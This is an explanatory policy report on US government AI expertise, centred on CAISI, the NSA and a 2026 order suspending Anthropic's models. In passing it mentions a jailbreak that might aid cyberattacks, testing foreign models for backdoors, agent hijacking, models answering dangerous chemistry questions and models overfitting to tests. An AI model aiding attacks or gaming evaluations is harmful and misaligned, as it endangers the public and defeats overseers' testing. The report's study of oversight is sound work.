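# Where government technical expertise on AI sits, and whether policymakers use it

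## What counts as AI expertise in government, and how to tell whether policy uses it

Frontier AI policy consists of the decisions governments now make about the most capable general-purpose AI models, including whether a company may release one, which countries may buy it, how tightly its maker must guard it, and which regulator oversees it. Technical expertise is the ability to examine, build, buy, inspect or measure AI systems themselves, and governments get it from both employees and contractors.

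Government AI experts often work in different organizations from the officials who make policy. CAISI, the US centre that tests frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Britain's testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Other experts work for armed forces, intelligence agencies, purchasing departments, privacy regulators and statistics offices. An official drafting a rule on frontier models may consult any of them or none. Outsiders have trouble telling whether the official used their expertise, since a government can truthfully report a consultation that changed nothing.

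### Five kinds of expertise

Testers use structured tests called evaluations to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might ask a new model to break into a dummy computer network. If it fails, the tester has to work out whether the model lacks the skill or the test was poorly designed, because the same model may get in with better tools and more attempts.

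Building and running a system is a longer job. *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), a set of proposals from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, gives the example of a US Social Security Administration project to support disability claims processing with AI. In a project like that, somebody has to connect the model to the claims records, keep checking its error rate and take it out of service if the rate climbs.

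A buyer has to read bids from several vendors and judge whether the accuracy each one advertises would hold up on the agency's own files. US officials said they had difficulty getting hold of data scientists for this, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

Data protection authorities, the independent national bodies that enforce privacy law, are among the regulators that inspect firms. An inspector may need to establish from a company's files, against its wishes, which personal data went into a training set and whether the company had legal grounds to use them.

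Statisticians are responsible for measuring AI in the economy. *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) draws on US Census data about how workers use AI in their jobs. To produce such data, statisticians have to word questions about "using AI" so that they mean the same to a nurse and a programmer, and then work out how far the answers apply to people outside the sample.

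All five jobs draw on some mixture of coding, statistics and mathematics, so a good recruit could learn any of them. But a person who does one well can't move straight into another. A tester who can get a model to behave dangerously in a laboratory won't necessarily know what it should cost to run for five years, and officials who spoke to GAO also found AI costs hard to understand. A contracts officer knows procurement law but may be unable to tell whether a vendor tuned its product to the test. An engineer on a claims system knows one model in one setting, whereas frontier testers look for abilities that nobody has yet put to use. An inspector has to gather evidence that will hold up in court. A statistician can report that a fifth of firms use a product without having a view on whether it is safe.

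Federal agencies name AI governance and AI testing as separate needs. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and science education, interviewed 22 staff of agencies and government-funded laboratories for a report to Congress. Interviewees from eight agencies named AI policy or governance as a present or future need, and interviewees from three named the testing and evaluation of AI systems (NSF, 2024). The report also cites a White House task force's survey of 161 respondents at 36 agencies, over half of whom thought their organisation lacked the right posts to build, manage or procure AI.

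### How governments count experts

Job codes are the easiest way to count AI experts in the US government, but the data science code covers only an estimated 2 per cent of them. The government sorts civilian posts into numbered job categories called occupational series, and in March 2023 the data science series held 322 people. NSF estimated that 7,434 civilian employees did AI work across all series, including 148 in data science, 1,287 in IT management, 1,072 in computer science and several hundred in the catch-all series for administration and programme analysis.

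The larger figure is also uncertain. NSF took vacancy notices from January 2022 onwards, calculated the share in each series that contained an AI or machine-learning keyword, and multiplied that share by the number of people in the series. This assumes that current staff resemble those agencies are advertising for, so the estimate would be too high if agencies had only recently begun to ask for AI skills. NSF noted that its keywords missed some relevant notices, which would make the estimate too low. The choice of keywords matters more than either problem. Adding data and analytics terms raises the civilian total to 28,595, and with software and computing terms it reaches 62,734.

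Congress tried to fix the codes with a 2020 law that told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to create a series for AI work or update an existing one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that OPM had done neither, and GAO still listed its recommendation as open in May 2024. By then OPM had chosen to issue guidance instead. *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) told agencies that AI work could fall under many series. To count, the work must be regular, take at least 25 per cent of the person's time, and require AI skills at the point of hiring. A lawyer who spends one day a week on AI models fails that test, as does a physicist with a doctorate in machine learning whom an agency hired to run a grants programme, although a policy office that needed quick advice on AI might well call either of them first.

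The codes are now changing. OPM has begun reviewing more than 600 job series, as Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported in November. It started with the IT series and wants to cut the number of classifications by at least a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires*. The review may produce better categories, but it will also make the new counts hard to compare with the old ones.

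Britain counts civil servants by profession, a career grouping that runs across departments. The digital and data profession includes delivery managers and user researchers as well as data scientists, while an economist or engineer who builds models may belong to another profession.

Job codes and professions both miss experts employed outside government. The US government pays for 42 research centres run by outside organisations, with roughly 150,000 staff. NSF found AI skills in 3.8 per cent of the centres' job advertisements and applied that share to their workforce to estimate that they have about 5,700 AI professionals. That is three-quarters as many as in the whole civilian civil service, and they are generally not federal employees. An academic on loan to an agency can likewise remain employed by the university. Other experts are government employees only temporarily. Robles (2026),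 in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, put the intake of one two-year US programme at about 500 engineers. Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Nearly 378,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), so NSF's 2023 figures describe the civil service before these changes.

Another approach is to count the AI systems agencies use. US agencies must report how they use AI, and for 2025 they listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The trade outlet FedScoop put the growth at nearly 70 per cent rather than 105, with a similar total for 2025, so the two must have used different figures for 2024. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.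 It includes pilots, plans and abandoned projects, and about 9 per cent of the entries are retired. Earlier inventories were worse. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of 20 agency inventories for 2022, and two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

Even a complete inventory of an agency's AI tools would show little about its staff's AI expertise, because an agency can list forty tools and employ nobody who understands how they work. When GAO audited the US tax agency's use of AI in 2026, it made separate recommendations that the agency include every AI use in its inventory and identify which AI skills it lacked.

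### How expertise reaches a decision

Expertise is surest to shape policy when the experts' own organisation has the legal power to decide. For example, a data protection authority that finds a company using personal data unlawfully can order it to stop, and the company can appeal.

A duty to consult gives the experts much less. A statute or executive order may tell a department to act "in consultation with" a named agency. On its face, the phrase only requires the department to seek that agency's opinion. It doesn't specify how long the agency has, what it may look at or whether anyone must reply. Some rules go further and require officials to apply the evidence itself. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls this "imposed use" and gives the example of budgets that depend on whether agencies have adopted evidence-backed programmes.

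Opponents, journalists and legislators can cite a published finding, such as an audit or a set of test results, so a minister who ignores it may have to explain why, even though the finding is not binding.

Seconded advisers work inside the office that writes the policy, so they see drafts early and can informally talk colleagues out of bad ideas. This may do more good than a formal submission, but it leaves almost no written record. A contractor's report does leave one, but the department that paid for it chose the question and often decides whether anyone else may read the report.

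### What it means to use expert knowledge

The American sociologist Carol Weiss set out seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Most people mean direct use, where a finding changes a decision. Weiss thought this was rare and mostly confined to narrow, low-level matters, because it requires several conditions at once. Somebody must have a defined decision to make and the power to make it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, reach officials while they are still working on the problem, make sense to them, and not run against strong political interests.

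This pessimism may not fully apply to AI, because Weiss was writing about social research, and a test of an AI model can be much more clear-cut than a study of school reform. The National Research Council allows for exceptions such as census totals, which are used almost by formula to allocate seats in Congress. Model tests seldom come with a formula, so someone still has to decide how much hacking skill is too much.

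Concepts and generalisations from research can also gradually become part of how officials define a problem, until nobody remembers where they came from. Weiss considered this the more common kind of influence, but she noted that half-true ideas spread the same way, which she called "endarkenment".

Officials also cite evidence to justify choices they have already made. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell asks why governments keep commissioning research that they then do not follow. Electoral pressure or lack of time might explain why they ignore the results, but not why they keep paying for more. Boswell argues that expertise has symbolic uses. It can make an organisation look competent (its legitimising function) and lend authority to a position the organisation already holds (its substantiating function).

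*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) describes signs that distinguish these uses. Officials who want knowledge to do their job better follow the research closely, take up its findings and have no particular wish to publicise this. Those who want legitimacy keep looser ties with the researchers and publicise the connection widely. Those who want support for a position care about the topic and the conclusion, pay little attention to method, and publicise selectively. Real cases mix these uses. *The return of the expert* (Boswell, 2020) identifies all three in the British government's early Covid press conferences, along with a fourth, using scientists as insurance, to take the blame if things went wrong.

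These categories are hard to apply to a particular decision. As the National Research Council notes, nobody can observe officials' thinking, and the officials themselves probably could not distinguish the categories sharply. A usable test therefore has to rest on observable evidence, and four questions can be answered that way.

1. Did officials ask the experts in time? Weiss's conditions for direct use include findings that arrive while the choice is still open. Advice that comes afterwards can only justify it.
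2. Could the experts examine the system? Weiss also wanted findings that were firm and fitted the decision at hand. Without access to the model, its test results or the company's files, a specialist can offer only a general opinion, and the agency's name may be worth more to the government than what it has to say.
3. Did the decision answer their findings? This adapts Boswell's sign of close interest and take-up. A government that rejects the advice and gives reasons has answered it.
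4. Can an outsider check? Publicity alone is a poor guide, because officials in search of legitimacy are the keenest to announce that they listened. An outsider needs to be able to set the finding beside the decision.

A "no" to the last question can mean that use is unknown rather than absent. Officials who make real use of expertise have no particular reason to publicise it, and in defence or intelligence work they may have strong reasons to keep quiet. The questions also miss slow influence, such as that of an adviser whose way of framing the problem remains in use after the secondment ends. Even four clear "yes" answers would not prove that the experts changed anything, since the government might have made the same choice without them.

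### An invented order

Suppose a government's security advisers agree on a Friday to stop a company from publishing the weights of its new model, the file of numbers that would let anyone run it. They believe the model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. The law requires the trade ministry to act "in consultation with" the national AI testing centre. On Monday morning the ministry sends the centre a draft order and asks for comments by Wednesday morning.

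The centre has never had access to the model. Two of its staff read the company's published safety report and send the ministry a page and a half of comments. They write that they cannot confirm the claim about cyberattacks because the published results come from a practice network with no defenders. They say a week of access to the model would settle most of the doubt. They add that the draft's definition of an "autonomous" attack would also cover ordinary security software. The ministry narrows the definition, changes nothing else and issues the order on Thursday, describing it as made "in consultation with" the centre.

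Officials did not ask the experts in time. The advisers had made the choice three days before the draft went out, and two days would have been too short for testing anyway. The experts also could not examine the system. The decision addressed their minor point, about the definition, but not their major one, that nobody had shown the model could do what the order assumed. Outsiders can read only the phrase in the order, because the page and a half stays in the ministry's files.

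The public record would still show that the ministry consulted the centre, and the minister could accurately tell parliament that the experts' comments had improved the text.

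## The US standards agency and the 2026 order against Anthropic's models

NIST is the US government's measurement laboratory and does not license or ban products. It keeps the national standards of measurement, and companies use its methods to calibrate instruments and check product quality. Its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a budget hearing.

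In July 2026 NIST started a programme to test and compare AI models in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Congress gave the agency $56 million for AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, about 3 per cent of its budget.

### CAISI's job, staff and money

The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, recalled Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The think tank IFP describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments. In September 2026 President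 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. By the end of that month the centre had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was still called CAISI when Commerce acted against Anthropic.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the agency's mandate, which is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The agency makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and lobbies other governments against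 rules that Washington considers burdensome to American firms.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams at the centre. The cyber team measures whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agent security team studies the hijacking of AI agents and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The frontier assessment team compares American and foreign systems and builds the infrastructure to run large evaluations quickly. Much of the work is slow reading, and IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see, for example, whether it solved a problem by brute force.

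NIST gives no headcount for these teams, and none of them was hiring at the end of September 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, called the centre "tiny". IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the centre's $15 million budget for 2026 would pay for about 43 people if it spent nothing on computing or contracts. Staff on loan from elsewhere could raise the number.

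Congress appropriated $10 million of that $15 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. The other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI seventeen tasks. IFP estimated that a minimal version of them would cost $26 million a year and the full set $84 million. IFP wants a bigger centre, but it estimated costs task by task and checked its staffing estimates against similar organisations. Before the events of June, the administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's lower figure.

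Money also limits whom the centre can hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI has nonetheless recruited some well-known specialists, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend.

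### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell gives a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still in onboarding, and an official explained only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

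Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the administration. It had declined the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

In early May, during Fall's first weeks, the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, and CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

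On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees. The administration's April budget request, by contrast, had included $5 million for CAISI's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models".

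One reasonable argument for the pause is that a detailed report on what a model can attack may also help attackers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted part of this argument. In a letter of 26 June to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical. But he pointed out that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models, and he asked the two men to allow publication "to the extent possible".

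The centre has resumed publication only in part, if at all. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the centre must have finished that work after the reported instruction. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre to measure how far models help novices with potentially dangerous work, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale ran about 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. But a contractor published DualChem, and the Associated Press was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

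### The order of 12 June

In June 2026, Anthropic was offering two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials were already nervous about Mythos. Anthropic had limited an earlier preview to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had hurriedly called bank chief executives to a meeting about it.

The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon. A researcher there had found a jailbreak that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon chief executive Andy Jassey told the government about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dealt with Amazon, although his department does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

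On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States. Under the "deemed export" provision of US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. It is disputed whether those rules clearly cover a model that stays on American servers while customers use it over the internet. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

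Most of what outsiders know about the reasons for the order is second-hand. The letter was still not public three days later, when Hoefer (2026) wrote *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Reddie says the jailbreak was in Fable 5, whereas Hoefer says it was in Mythos. Anthropic said the same behaviour was widely available from other models, and at least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work thought it was ordinary defensive research. One report, citing a single source, gave a different motive, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

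The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter removed the licence requirement for listed major US firms and government agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, nearly three weeks after the original order, Lutnick lifted the rest of the ban, saying that the company had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV.

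### CAISI's part in imposing the order

Politico named Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of export controls at Commerce (Jeffrey Kessler) and three White House aides as the officials who weighed in on the initial response. None of them worked for CAISI or NIST. Transformer repeated the list and concluded that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" and that the decision resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his former AI adviser, David Sacks.

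CAISI was nonetheless in a much better position than the testing centre in the invented order, which had never seen the model. According to Transformer, CAISI's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. The public does not know what the staff found or whether the people on Politico's list read it.

The most important claim to check was Anthropic's main defence, that other models on the market would do the same thing. If that was true, cutting foreigners off from two models would have denied an attacker very little. A team that already had access to the models could probably have tested the claim within days by giving several of them the same requests and comparing the answers. CAISI has a team for quick comparisons of this kind, but neither Transformer nor Hoefer describes anyone asking for one before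 the order went out.

Other facts make "bypassed" too strong a word. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and Lutnick could have asked for its results at any time. In April he had also invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with Commerce, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Reuters article citing The Information. If that is right, Cairncross, who took part in the discussions, was one of the people responsible for CAISI and may have brought its findings with him. But a manager is a weak substitute for the person who ran the test, particularly when the argument depends on a technical detail.

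Officials told CAISI's head about the problem but apparently did not involve him in the decision. His staff could examine the model. Nobody outside government can tell whether the order responded to their findings, because the test results and, at least at first, the order itself were secret. The evidence fits Transformer's word "peripherally" better than a claim that the decision-makers knew nothing of CAISI's work.

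### CAISI's part in lifting it

Fall had more to do after the order. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the following Monday, 15 June. He was still holding them in Washington later that week while Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models at the G7 summit in France. Lutnick's stated reasons for retreating were also technical. He cited safeguards and safety concerns that the company had dealt with.

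CAISI is well suited to checking a repaired safeguard. Testers retry the reported attack, try variations on it and count how often they succeed. They also have to check that the repair hasn't made the model refuse legitimate security work. The results would have given Lutnick a good reason to lift the ban or to keep it.

However, the public explanation does not link Lutnick's decision to any such result. His letter of 26 June refers to "appropriate safeguards" without identifying a test or who conducted it. CAISI was under instructions not to publish its model reviews, so even if it tested the new safeguard before 30 June, outsiders could not compare the result with his decision.

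Other explanations also fit these events. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. A group of cybersecurity experts had written to the government asking it to reverse the order. The partial restoration also depended heavily on who the customers were, and a model test can't show whether a bank or an agency belongs on a list of trusted partners.

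The claim that the government used CAISI when it lifted the order therefore rests mainly on the meetings. They show that officials consulted Fall's team, and there is no such evidence for the days before 12 June. They don't show that the team's findings changed the outcome, because a government that wanted to back down for commercial or diplomatic reasons could have held the same meetings and given the same explanation.

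### The delay to GPT-5.6

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Transformer found that CAISI had only a minor role in that decision too. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. Hostility towards Anthropic may therefore explain why Burns lost his job, but it cannot be the whole reason CAISI had so little part in decisions about frontier models.

Anthropic received a formal order about models that people were already using, so the date, the legal instrument and the effect on customers soon became known. A delayed launch is harder to trace, because no customer loses access to a model and there may be no formal order. The National CIO Review described some companies adjusting their launches while dealing with government review requests, under arrangements in which developers voluntarily submit models. A company that depends on the government's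 goodwill for its next launch has little reason to complain about such a request.

In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the companies credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, although CAISI may have shared findings privately.

### Closer to the White House

In July the White House launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for finding software vulnerabilities and managing access to certain advanced models. The National CIO Review noted that CAISI was missing from the list of participants. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after about three months. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had been in the job for three weeks, became acting head. In November the centre still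 had no permanent leader.

By contrast, CyberScoop's article on Fall's departure said that the White House had elevated the centre's work and was making it one of the main ways of judging frontier models. Events in the autumn partly support this. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

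This would improve timing, since the officials, like seconded advisers, would see drafts early. But they would also become easier to pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence. When the reporting line is informal, outsiders can't see what the office asked for or whether it sent a result back for changes. The arrangement also depends on the particular people involved. Later that month the White House fired Cairncross (Lim 2026, *White House fires National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross*).

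### Test results and political judgement

Even if CAISI's full results had been available on 12 June, officials could still have had good reasons to go against them. A test can estimate how often an attack gets past a safeguard, but it can't settle how much risk the country should accept, what a sudden shutdown would cost American allies, or how seriously to take an intelligence report about a foreign hacking group. Those judgements belong to people who answer to voters or to Congress. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale, which builds such tests, told FedScoop that the government has to be the one to "ultimately make the policy decisions".

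Hoefer points out that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. He distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model. On an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. On a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is reason enough, even if other available tools have it too. Anthropic's defence would be strong under the first approach and nearly irrelevant under the second. Lutnick could not settle the choice between them by testing, because it is a matter of policy.

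These are good arguments against letting testers decide, but much weaker arguments for deciding without them. Officials who believe that a capability alone justifies restriction still need to know whether the model has it, which was in dispute in June. Officials who judge that a shutdown is justified despite its drawbacks can explain in writing why the test results did not change their decision. In a real emergency, they could issue the order first and the explanation a week later. If the results are classified, the explanation could go to the congressional intelligence committees, with a short public version.

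Hoefer wants something stricter, a published standard stating which findings trigger which restrictions. That would make decisions more predictable for companies, but models improve quickly, so a threshold may be out of date within months, and developers may train their models to stay just below it. Fenkell makes a related point, that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Requiring officials to see the test results and answer them avoids this problem because it sets no threshold in advance. But officials could comply with a paragraph of boilerplate, so the requirement would work only if someone outside the department, such as an inspector general or a committee of Congress, could compare the answer with the test report.

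Such a duty would also be less useful if the White House could influence the results before they were written down. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Writing CAISI's position into law would give its staff some protection, and members of both parties in Congress have tried to do that.

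### The bills on CAISI

CAISI has no basis in statute. The executive branch created it, changed its mandate and renamed it twice without a vote in Congress, and as Transformer notes, nobody in government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The bill that went furthest in the summer of 2026, H.R. 9363, would have put the centre into law largely unchanged. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment to that effect but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer gave a different explanation, that House rules stop such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million.

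The later proposals are far more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would change | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI's existing role into law, authorises $20 million a year and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
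| Great American AI Act | Moves CAISI out of NIST, authorises $100 million and has it license outside auditors of AI models | Draft only, not introduced by the summer; a clause overriding state AI laws cost it most Democratic support |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and lets CAISI limit how fast developers increase capabilities | Bipartisan discussion draft, December 2026 |
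| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before release of an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks | New in December 2026, from Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Relies on independent checks, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised version, December 2026, from Representative Lori Trahan |

None of these would directly require an official to respond to a test result. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish, but if the law were otherwise unchanged, Lutnick could still have issued the 12 June order. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to changing that, because government staff would test models before release against standards the government had already set. The Commerce Secretary could still block a release, but the evaluators would have had access to the model and been consulted first.

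Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, however, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. All five proposals also face a deadline, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

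## Defence and intelligence agencies and the classified testing of frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The order led officials to pause CAISI's public reports. It also gave the lead role in judging how well frontier models can hack to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

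The NSA is a strong candidate to test frontier models. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend the government's most sensitive ones, so they are well placed to judge whether a model has found a serious software flaw. Because they do nearly all of this work in secret, outsiders can find out who was supposed to test the models but very little about what the testers did.

### Where the defence experts work

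In 2023 the NSA set up an AI Security Center, mainly to advise defence contractors and AI companies on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. Measuring what a model can do to other people's systems is a different job, though it draws on many of the same skills. Trump expanded the centre's role in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the executive order. The memorandum requires the NSA (through the centre) and the heads of defence, energy and national intelligence to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

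The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, set up in 2022, works to bring AI into military use. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its staff should know how a model performs when an analyst or a logistics officer relies on it, but that won't tell them how much damage a skilled attacker could do with it.

Congress has tried to make the Pentagon look further ahead on AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (ETO AGORA) required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, who have the authority to act but would need specialists to tell them what a model can do. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have given the Chief Digital and AI Office a team of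 analysts to track China's progress towards advanced AI.

Outside organisations run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff know which facts would help somebody build one. An AI company can't safely work that out for itself. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the department's nuclear security agency to find out whether its models gave away dangerous nuclear knowledge. In 2025 the two announced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

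The Pentagon sponsors outside research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by two non-profits, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Like the energy laboratories, they are among the 42 federally funded centres. Their staff can hold security clearances, and the centres often stay with one sponsor for decades.

### Counting the Pentagon's AI staff

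A 2023 GAO audit found that the Pentagon had not fully defined who belonged to its civilian AI workforce or identified which posts needed AI skills. Nobody was responsible for finishing this work, and there was no timetable. GAO concluded that the department could not properly assess the state of a workforce it had ranked among its priorities since 2018.

The Pentagon has added AI roles, including one for testers, to its own system of codes for cyber jobs. These codes could give a better count of AI staff than the civil service's job series, but only if managers apply them to posts and keep them up to date.

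Several of the relevant offices have also shrunk. Nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists within the Chief Digital and AI Office, resigned in the spring of 2025, Politico reported. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half, to roughly 46 people. The office tests whether weapons and other systems, increasingly including ones that use AI, work in realistic conditions. The NSA reportedly planned to reduce its civilian staff by up to 2,000 that year. These figures don't include a count of the AI experts who left, and the Pentagon would struggle to count them because it hadn't identified its AI staff as of 2023.

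### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers frontier models. It put the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director) in charge and gave them 60 days. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Secretary (acting through NIST's director) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

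| Step | Who is in charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified test of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials | Not on the list |
| Design a voluntary framework with AI developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
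| Examine covered models before release | "The Federal Government" | Not specified |
| Choose "trusted partners" who get early access | Developers together with "the Federal Government" | Not specified |

NIST therefore has a say in designing the test but no guaranteed say in setting the threshold, which matters more because it determines which models the government asks to see. The Congressional Research Service describes a smaller role still, listing NIST under the voluntary framework but not under the classified test. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

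The division of labour probably had nothing to do with the quarrel over Anthropic's models in June. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the executive order's final text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Officials had therefore most likely settled on the NSA about three weeks before the Commerce Department's order.

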